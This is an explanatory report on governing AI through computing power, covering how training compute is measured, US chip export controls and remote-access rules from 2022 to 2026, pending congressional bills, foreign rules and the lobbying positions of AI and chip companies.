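# Using Computing Power to Monitor and Enforce AI Rules: What Policymakers Want and What Can Be Measured

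## Why governments look at computing power

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Since about 2023, governments have treated it as a way to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. Officials can look for such a building or ask who sold the chips, but they have no comparable way to look for an algorithm. Some compute rules require chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers to report what they sell, own or use, while others ban certain sales. How well these rules work depends on what the companies can measure and whether anyone else can check the measurements.

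### One training run, from chip to account

An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that make up most AI computation. People also call it an accelerator or a GPU, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. A cluster is many AI chips linked by fast networking so that they can work on one job. Most AI developers rent clusters by opening an account with a cloud provider and sending programs and data to its chips over the internet. Policy papers call this remote access, and usually mean access to chips in another country. A workload is the job the chips are running, such as training a model or answering users.

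Trinity Large, a language model from the American start-up Arcee AI, shows how the three fit together. Training means feeding a model text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 17 trillion tokens on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. The engineers spread the model over groups of 128 chips, and the groups had to combine their results after every batch of 100 to 134 million tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the run lasted 33 days and puts the cost of the project at about $20 million. The token count and duration work out to some 140,000 batches, or one about every 20 seconds. Networking matters as much as the chips because, on slow links, the chips would have been idle most of the time.

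The account holder is harder to identify. A company called Prime Intellect managed the cluster, and NVIDIA lists Arcee as the customer and Prime Intellect as its partner. The technical report's description of the infrastructure does not say who owns the chips. Before the main run, Prime Intellect had used another company's machines for experiments, according to *Prime Intellect*, a customer story from the cloud provider Nebius. These layers of companies matter for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller or cloud provider establishes who a customer is and who owns it. If a cluster's owner rents it to an intermediary, the intermediary is the owner's customer, and the owner's check may never identify the company that trains the model.

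### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so multiplying two numbers and adding a third takes two FLOP. Engineers estimate that a training run takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a total, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Dividing the total by 2,048 chips and 33 days gives roughly 230 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, far below a B300's peak speed. Multiplying a cluster's rated speed by the time it ran will therefore overestimate the training it did.

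US export controls use a different measure. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, about the rating of an H100. The same chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 2,000 × 8 is also 16,000, so a manufacturer cannot change the rating by quoting the speed at another precision. TPP measures a chip's capacity and doesn't show what the chip has done.

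Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware, converts by peak speed on 8-bit numbers and warns that the result is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software. A B300 counts as somewhat more than two H100s, which puts Arcee's cluster at roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

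### Why compute and not data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the case for governing AI through computing power, or compute. Five of its nineteen authors were at OpenAI, and most of the others were at universities and policy institutes. The paper starts from the observation that compute matters for the most capable models. The amount used to train notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, while the number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers closed the gap by spending more on bigger clusters, which made compute more conspicuous as it became more important.

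Importance alone would not make compute governable, since talent is important too. Sastry and colleagues add four properties and rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, against them:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
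| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgements and not measurements, and they hold up unevenly.

Large computing clusters are detectable because of their physical demands, such as electricity. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. But Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not identify the models in it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that detection weakens sharply below around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about twice the size of Arcee's cluster.

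Compute is excludable because two people cannot use the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Data and algorithms lack this property once published, because anyone can copy them for free without removing the original. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A trained model is also a file that thieves can copy, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. This is one argument for regulating the development of models as well as their use.

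The paper's claim that compute is quantifiable, meaning easy to measure, report and verify, covers two different tasks. The first is counting chips and reading their specifications, which is easy for whoever has them. The second is measuring how much computation a given job used. The developer can do this from its own records, but an outsider has no meter to read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls counters built into the chip the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes.

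Concentration of supply is the property with the best evidence. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the leading chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Server makers then build the chips into machines for data centres. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers took over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output, most of which went into phones, PCs and other products. An inspector looking for AI chips would therefore learn more at a packaging plant than at a processor factory.

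Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or what they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This concentration may not be permanent. The same analysis found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power within China, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused.

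### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Policies that use compute have different purposes, which Sastry and colleagues divide into visibility, allocation and enforcement. A measure that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

Visibility means knowing who is building which AI systems. A government can require reports of large training runs, or keep a registry of chips from factory to scrapyard. A registry would help against diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. Ping-based location verification, which times how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place, would also help. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server.

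Allocation means deciding who gets compute. The United States and the European Union have each put about $50 billion into subsidies for chip manufacturing, and the United States and Britain fund shared computing for researchers who could not otherwise afford it. Export controls are also a form of allocation, since they deny chips to some buyers.

Enforcement means stopping or punishing a breach. A cloud provider can do this by closing a customer's account. More ambitious proposals rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that report on, limit or permit its use. Many of these depend on attestation, in which the chip produces a statement, signed with a secret key built into it, that proves its identity and the state of its software. A regulator could then, for example, let a chip run at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. "Computing Power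 and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 paper, described some ideas for governing computing power as ready for pilots and others as dependent on fundamental research, and its authors disagreed about which were desirable.

The categories overlap. For example, a government that refuses chips to a company for breaking a safety rule is using allocation as enforcement, and it needs enough visibility to know about the breach.

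### Privacy and the concentration of power

Proponents of using compute to govern AI also describe its risks. Nearly everything people do now involves computation, so a report on someone's computing can expose private life or trade secrets. Cloud customers already want assurance that their provider is not looking at their work, and a duty to monitor them conflicts with that. Once a regulator holds the information, it can leak from there too. Sastry and colleagues warn that because economies and politics increasingly depend on compute, central authority over it could lead to regulatory capture by corporations, entrenched inequality and the suppression of dissent, among other harms. A remote off-switch adds a technical danger, because an attacker might find a way to use it.

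The paper's main safeguard is to regulate only industrial clusters, leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone. This works only as long as dangerous capabilities require industrial clusters. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need fewer than 500 of the same chips in three years. The paper argues that the most capable models of any given year will still come from the few developers with the most compute. That is a good answer to concerns about the leading developers, but controlling a fixed capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, would mean extending the rule to smaller clusters every year, and with them to more users who pose no danger. Specialised models make this worse because they can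 reach high performance on a narrow task with far less compute than general models.

### Who knows what

Before October 2023, when a US executive order (since repealed) introduced reporting duties, only AI companies knew the details of their largest training runs, and the US government typically learned of a new model when the public did. Much of the information a regulator would want does exist, but different companies hold different parts of it:

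| Level | Who | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Chipmaker | Rated speed, number sold, direct buyer | Where the chip goes after resale |
| Chip | Server maker | Which chips are in which machine, delivery address | Where the machine goes after resale |
| Cluster | Data-centre operator | Power use, cooling, who leases the space | What tenants' chips are running |
| Account | Cloud provider | Account holder, payments, number of chips and hours rented | Purpose of the job, users behind a reseller |
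| Account | Customer | Code, data, model, total FLOP | Sometimes, who owns the chips |
| All | Government | Permits, customs records, satellite images, mandatory reports | Most of the rest, unless it asks |

One company may appear in several rows. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents them out and trains its own models, so it can see the whole chain for its own work. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent almost everything they use. Epoch AI's list of record-sized data centres has separate columns for owner and user, which can be different companies. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic uses it.

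Outsiders have to infer even the upper rows. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the customers' capital spending. From such figures, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have a known owning company. They write of chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so it probably measures computing power. Public sources tie only 15 percent to an identified site, though that search covered only large facilities. Estimates of use are even less certain. The estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and other uses.

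Outsiders learn about a training run from what the developer chooses to publish. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of disclosure across language model releases, checks whether developers disclose the compute used in the final run, its duration, the type and number of chips, and the compute provider. Arcee and its partners published the chips and the duration, and enough about the model for anyone to calculate the training compute in FLOP.

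## Government rules and bills since 2022

American rules on AI chips started as trade restrictions on China. An exporter had to know what a chip could do and where it was going, and could find out both by the day of sale. Later measures depend on facts that are harder to find out, such as who owns the buyer, what a cloud customer is training, or who is using a chip a year after delivery.

### The first chip controls

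*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 7 October, brought AI chips under export control. The rule covers advanced computing chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. It also tightened controls on goods bound for supercomputers and chip factories. Companies needed a licence to send these items to China, and BIS reviewed most applications for advanced chips under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant could show a good reason to approve.

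An exporter could usually tell from a data sheet whether a chip needed a licence. The supercomputer provision was harder to apply, because the exporter had to know what the buyer would build. BIS has one old method for checking such things, the end-use check, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The check works only if the host government lets the officials in. A second October 2022 rule allowed BIS to tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevented these checks, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

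The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the chip rule a year later. Nvidia had designed versions of its chips for China that fell just under the 2022 limits, so BIS changed the test to one based on total processing performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still describes a military purpose, which is to restrict technologies that China needs to modernise its armed forces. But the revision also extended licensing to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips were going. Even an exporter shipping to Singapore, for example, now had to find out who owned the customer.

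### Reports on training runs and cloud customers

Neither chip rule gave officials information about the models trained on the chips. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 required developers planning very large training runs to report them to the Commerce Department, along with how they protected the finished model and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired a large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. BIS proposed in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

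Companies could answer from their own records, but the government had no independent way to check what they reported.

In January 2024 BIS went further with a related proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule for American companies that rent out servers, storage and networking. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The identity checks would also apply to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

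The identity checks resemble what banks do, but the reports are harder to produce because a cloud provider usually can't see what job a customer is running. Under the BIS draft, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would have "knowledge" if it was aware of a high probability that reportable training was happening, and officials could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. The draft did not settle which models counted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical definition later, and that the general wording could cover every sufficiently large model.

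The draft rule's identity checks came from a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and its training reports came from Biden's AI order. BIS had not made the rule final when Trump revoked the AI order, which removed the basis for the training reports.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which tried to manage the worldwide spread of AI chips by sorting countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips freely, China and other adversaries remained shut out, and most countries fell in between, with limits on how much computing power each could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security also put the parameters of certain advanced, unpublished models under export control, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

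These limits were cumulative, whereas earlier controls applied to one shipment at a time, so BIS would have needed a running total of the computing power that each country and company had received. It planned to count in TPP because chips differ so much in performance. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, an order below 26.9 million TPP, which the White House estimated at about 1,700 advanced chips, needed no licence. Data-centre owners who wanted much more could apply for a special authorisation.

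BIS issued a second rule that week for the factories that make and package chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed the risk that customers might order AI chips but describe them as something else. Factories now had to presume that certain advanced processors were controlled data-centre chips unless they had grounds to conclude otherwise.

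The factory rule survived, but the Diffusion Rule was repealed. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026, so exporters relied on the announcement for eighteen months.

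The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies explore location-verification features on advanced chips as a way to keep them out of countries of concern. These features would show whether chips stayed in a country, while a national limit governs only how many enter. The recommendation was not binding, but Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, cited it when a bill on chip location verification advanced in March 2026, Asianet Newsable reported.

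### The H20 and H200 decisions

Policy on sales to China changed direction several times in the same period. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the October 2023 rule. This stopped the sales, but in July the government said it would grant the licences. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell chips in China if the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Officials could have used these payments to work out how much the companies sold, but not who used the chips. The arrangement does not seem to have led to much trade. After meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2025, Senator Mike Rounds said that the company was not selling chips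 in China.

That month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful. The terms are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. For the H200, its AMD equivalent and weaker chips, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter could certify a long list of facts. The main ones come from very different places:

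| What the exporter must establish | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| The chip's speed and memory bandwidth are below the limits | An independent US laboratory, which may test a sample from each batch |
| Shipments to China and Macau are no more than half of US shipments of the same product | The exporter's sales records |
| The sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users | The exporter's order book, and its knowledge of factories it does not own |
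| The buyer screens remote users and keeps out prohibited ones | The buyer in China |
| The identity of remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places | The buyer in China |

The first two conditions are easy to audit. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where a laboratory can test them and the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. The last two conditions depend on a buyer whom BIS can hardly inspect. Tang and Tran warn that a Chinese buyer could redirect chips after import, that shell companies could hide the real users, and that civilian and military use are hard to separate in China. BIS promised to confirm the certifications routinely. But it expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application,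 which leaves little time to investigate a Chinese company's customers.

Oddly, the rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in most countries outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of approval for H200s it planned to install in Shanghai than for the same chips in Malaysia.

The conditions have had little or no practical test. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government was restricting the purchases, and announced in November that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China (*Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, The Korea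 Times, 2026).

Tang and Tran also argue that the H200 decision left the purpose of the controls unclear. The government might want to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth, or influence the conditions under which it develops. Anyone drafting a rule needs to know which goal it serves, because each requires different information. A cap requires counting the chips in China, and the H200 rule's 50 percent limit is a rough cap. A policy that separates acceptable from unacceptable uses requires knowing who is using the chips and for what.

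### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese AI companies could rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. BIS had advised that export rules did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the user. The H200 rule first departed from that view by requiring lists of remote users, but only for chips sold under the rule's licences.

BIS changed its position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters and foreign data-centre operators now need a licence if a site will give companies based in China, or in other places under US arms embargoes, more computing power than that of about 750 H100s. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents this as bringing remote use into line with the existing limits on shipment. An operator that bought its chips lawfully may now need permission to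 take on a new tenant.

The rule also brought back some licensing by country. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies' facilities there are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month what it shipped, how much and to whom, according to the National Law Review (2026). A separate licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These requirements are much narrower than the Diffusion Rule's worldwide system, but the monthly reports would give BIS part of the running count that the earlier rule required.

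It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law extending export controls to cloud services, apparently because BIS thought it needed one. Congress has not passed that law, and a company challenging the rule in court could cite BIS's request.

### Four bills and the defence bill

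Until recently, Congress left most of these decisions to the Commerce Department. The annual defence bill is a rough measure of its growing interest, since lawmakers attach other measures to the bill because it has passed every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got the main chip proposal, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the bill. The act would have let American customers buy AI chips before companies could sell them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to include three chip measures.

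Pressure had risen sharply since late October, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. When Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its chairman, Tim Scott, named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as the committee's concerns (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

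Four bills deal directly with computing power. None was law on 5 December 2026.

| Bill | Main provisions | Progress | Defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips; chipmakers report credible signs of diversion | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 | Leaders have agreed to include it |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban on selling the most advanced chips to China; limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026 | Leaders have agreed to include it |
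| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce may require licences for remote access that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | The House has passed it | Not among the three measures |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards for people who report illegal chip exports | The Senate passed it in May 2026 | Not among the three measures |

The third measure in the package, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

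The Chip Security Act, or at least the way it was described, changed as it moved through Congress. The committee's account in March mentioned location verification and a study of further safeguards against misuse and theft. Eastland describes the version for the defence bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The difference could matter a great deal to a chipmaker, because tracking requires the chip, or software running on its server, to produce evidence of where it is, while a company might be able to monitor inventory with serial numbers and regular counts. In either case, the mechanism must be able to prevent diversion, which is difficult for a method that reveals a missing chip only after it has gone.

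Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act also conflict. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on selling China Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation newer than the H200. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version circulating in November as a permanent ban. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that the bill as introduced would instead have required Commerce to give congressional committees 30 days' notice before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked a licence by joint resolution. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, so Congress would seldom have stopped a licence that the president wanted. An outright ban is simpler to apply because officials would need to know only what the chip is and who is buying it, as they did in 2022.

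The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority over rented chips. It might also reach data centres inside the United States, because it would let Commerce directly regulate foreigners' access to chips there. An export licence can set conditions on how chips are used abroad, an approach that the experts Tang and Tran consulted thought quite workable. Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, so conditions can't be imposed on them this way.

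The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act relies on informants and needs no new technology. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a person whose original information led to a successful case would receive between 10 and 30 percent of the fines, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill would also give BIS 120 days from enactment to set up a secure website for reports, and it would protect employees from retaliation. There is a good case for this approach because large-scale smuggling requires people to falsify paperwork, repack servers and arrange payments, and some of them will know what the chips are for. The office of Senator Rounds, who introduced the bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. The bill would be less useful against a Chinese company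 that rents chips openly, or against a smuggling ring whose members are all beyond the reach of American law.

The defence bill is unfinished. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, without comparable chip provisions, and a Senate vote to begin debate had failed the week before, as MeriTalk reported in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators have since been writing a joint text. Scott, the last leader whose approval the chip measures needed, gave it on 3 December. The text was not yet public on 4 December, and both houses still have to vote on it. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

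### Rules outside the United States

The European Union uses compute to decide which AI models need closer supervision. Under its AI Act, a developer whose training run exceeds a set number of FLOP must notify the European Commission, which then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise. Developers must also document the computation, time and energy that training took. These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. They resemble Biden's reporting order more than the chip controls, because the EU relies on figures from developers and does not track the hardware.

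China has responded to American chip rules by controlling what its own companies buy. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese authorities have approved foreign chips selectively, told companies to avoid them unless strictly necessary, and in some cases required buyers to purchase domestic chips as well, under a "70:30" ratio. Beijing is also wary of tracking. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or shut-off functions. Tang and Tran expect that stricter monitoring of any kind will strengthen China's preference for its own hardware. If so, Washington will learn more about the American chips in China as it adds conditions, but those chips will make up a smaller share of the country's computing power.

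Malaysia has become a test of whether countries that host data centres will collect information themselves. Chinese companies rent computing power there, and American prosecutors have described smuggling routes that pass through the country. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators know both figures, and a regulator could check one against the other. A hundred servers with eight H100s each draw about one megawatt before cooling, so an operator that declared 800 such chips but used 20 megawatts would have to explain what other equipment was using the power.

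## What company leaders have asked for and opposed

Parts of these government rules resemble earlier proposals from AI companies. In May 2023, when no American rule required large training runs to be reported, OpenAI and Microsoft both asked the government to require licences for the most advanced AI development. By 2025 companies were arguing mainly about who should be allowed to buy chips, with Anthropic wanting tighter export controls and Nvidia wanting looser ones. Cloud companies' positions depended on whose chips a rule would affect.

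### Licences for models and data centres

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the United States should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for powerful AI models. Asked how to set the threshold for licensing, he said the easiest measure was the amount of compute used in training, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a test of what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write.

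Six days later Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published "Governance of superintelligence" on OpenAI's website. They proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as compute. They wrote that tracking compute and energy use could help make the idea workable. They also wanted companies to be free to build less capable models without licences or audits.

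A licensing requirement would have burdened OpenAI less than it would have burdened its challengers. OpenAI already had a leading model and the staff to deal with a regulator, while a company trying to catch up would have needed permission first. The exemption would have protected small developers but not OpenAI's closest rivals. The proposal was technically reasonable, but OpenAI's enthusiasm for licensing faded. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release models would be disastrous. Training compute had not become harder to measure in those two years, so the change probably had more to do with politics and the number of products OpenAI now had to release.

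Microsoft's "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future", published on 25 May 2023, proposed that companies should develop and run the most capable models only in licensed data centres, whose operators would have to meet security standards. It also proposed know-your-customer checks like those in banking, so that companies would know who was using powerful models. Cloud companies already had most of the information for such checks. Microsoft owned many such data centres, supplied OpenAI's computing power and had invested billions of dollars in the company. It would have been among the first to get a licence, and smaller cloud companies would have had to spread the cost of compliance over fewer customers.

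### Who should get the chips

Anthropic has argued for export controls more consistently than any other large AI developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case in a January 2025 essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that came close to the leading American models at a much lower reported cost. Amodei disagreed with the many commentators who concluded that the controls had failed. He argued that developers spend what they save through efficiency on training better models, so each chip becomes more valuable and the number China can get matters more.

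In April 2025 Anthropic asked the US government to tighten the AI Diffusion Rule by lowering the limit on orders that middle-tier countries could place without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement. It also cited smugglers hiding chips in a false pregnancy bump and among live lobsters, stories that Nvidia dismissed as tall tales. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party.

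The ban on chip sales to China that Amodei favours on security grounds would also help his company, Anthropic. Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, and a chip that China can't buy may end up in a data centre that Anthropic rents. Anthropic sells no chips, so it would lose no hardware revenue. Amodei's argument could still be right, and it fits the evidence that the most capable models need the most compute.

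Other companies wanted a looser Diffusion Rule. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to keep the security standards for data centres but drop the numerical limits for middle-tier countries, which included Switzerland, Poland and India. Google told the White House in March that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. OpenAI suggested keeping the three tiers but changing them to help friendly countries adopt American AI. All three companies had customers or building plans in countries the limits would have affected.

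The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act and that Amazon's cloud division had told Senate staff it did too. The bill would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers. So Microsoft supported limits on sending chips to Chinese buyers after opposing limits on sending them to its own foreign sites. Both positions are defensible on security grounds because Microsoft controls its own sites, but both would also have gotten it more chips.

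Each group of companies has something to gain and something to lose:

| Companies | What tighter chip rules could bring them | What the rules could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors; more chips for the data centres they rent | Reports to government; fewer places abroad to build or rent |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Earlier delivery of scarce chips; an advantage over small cloud companies in compliance | Foreign customers and sites; the expense of checking customers |
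| Nvidia | Less pressure for a total ban, if milder rules satisfy Congress | Sales to China and to countries that supply it; the trust of foreign buyers |

People who otherwise favour strict controls disagree about remote access. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, supports restrictions on chipmaking equipment but thinks the Remote Access Security Act is a mistake. *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, by Schneider, Patel and Nanos, discusses the argument that renting chips to Chinese companies keeps the profit outside China and lets the owner cut them off later. The alternative is to close the Malaysian route altogether. Cloud companies with Chinese customers have an obvious reason to prefer renting.

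### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia sells to all these companies and to many of the foreign buyers that the rules restrict. It engages in public policy "to advance the long-term interests of the company and its shareholders", according to its *Public Policy and U.S. Federal Lobbying Compliance* (2025). The company attacked the Diffusion Rule as soon as the Biden administration published it. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) noted that the rule poorly suited a company seeking partnerships with governments around the world.

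Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan in May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists evidence of smuggling that had emerged by then or soon afterwards: H100s on open sale in a Shenzhen market, fraud charges against three men in Singapore, and a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over three months.

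That same month, Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after sale, according to the Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. If that was true, Huang's statement meant little, because a company that can't track its chips will not find much evidence that they have been diverted.

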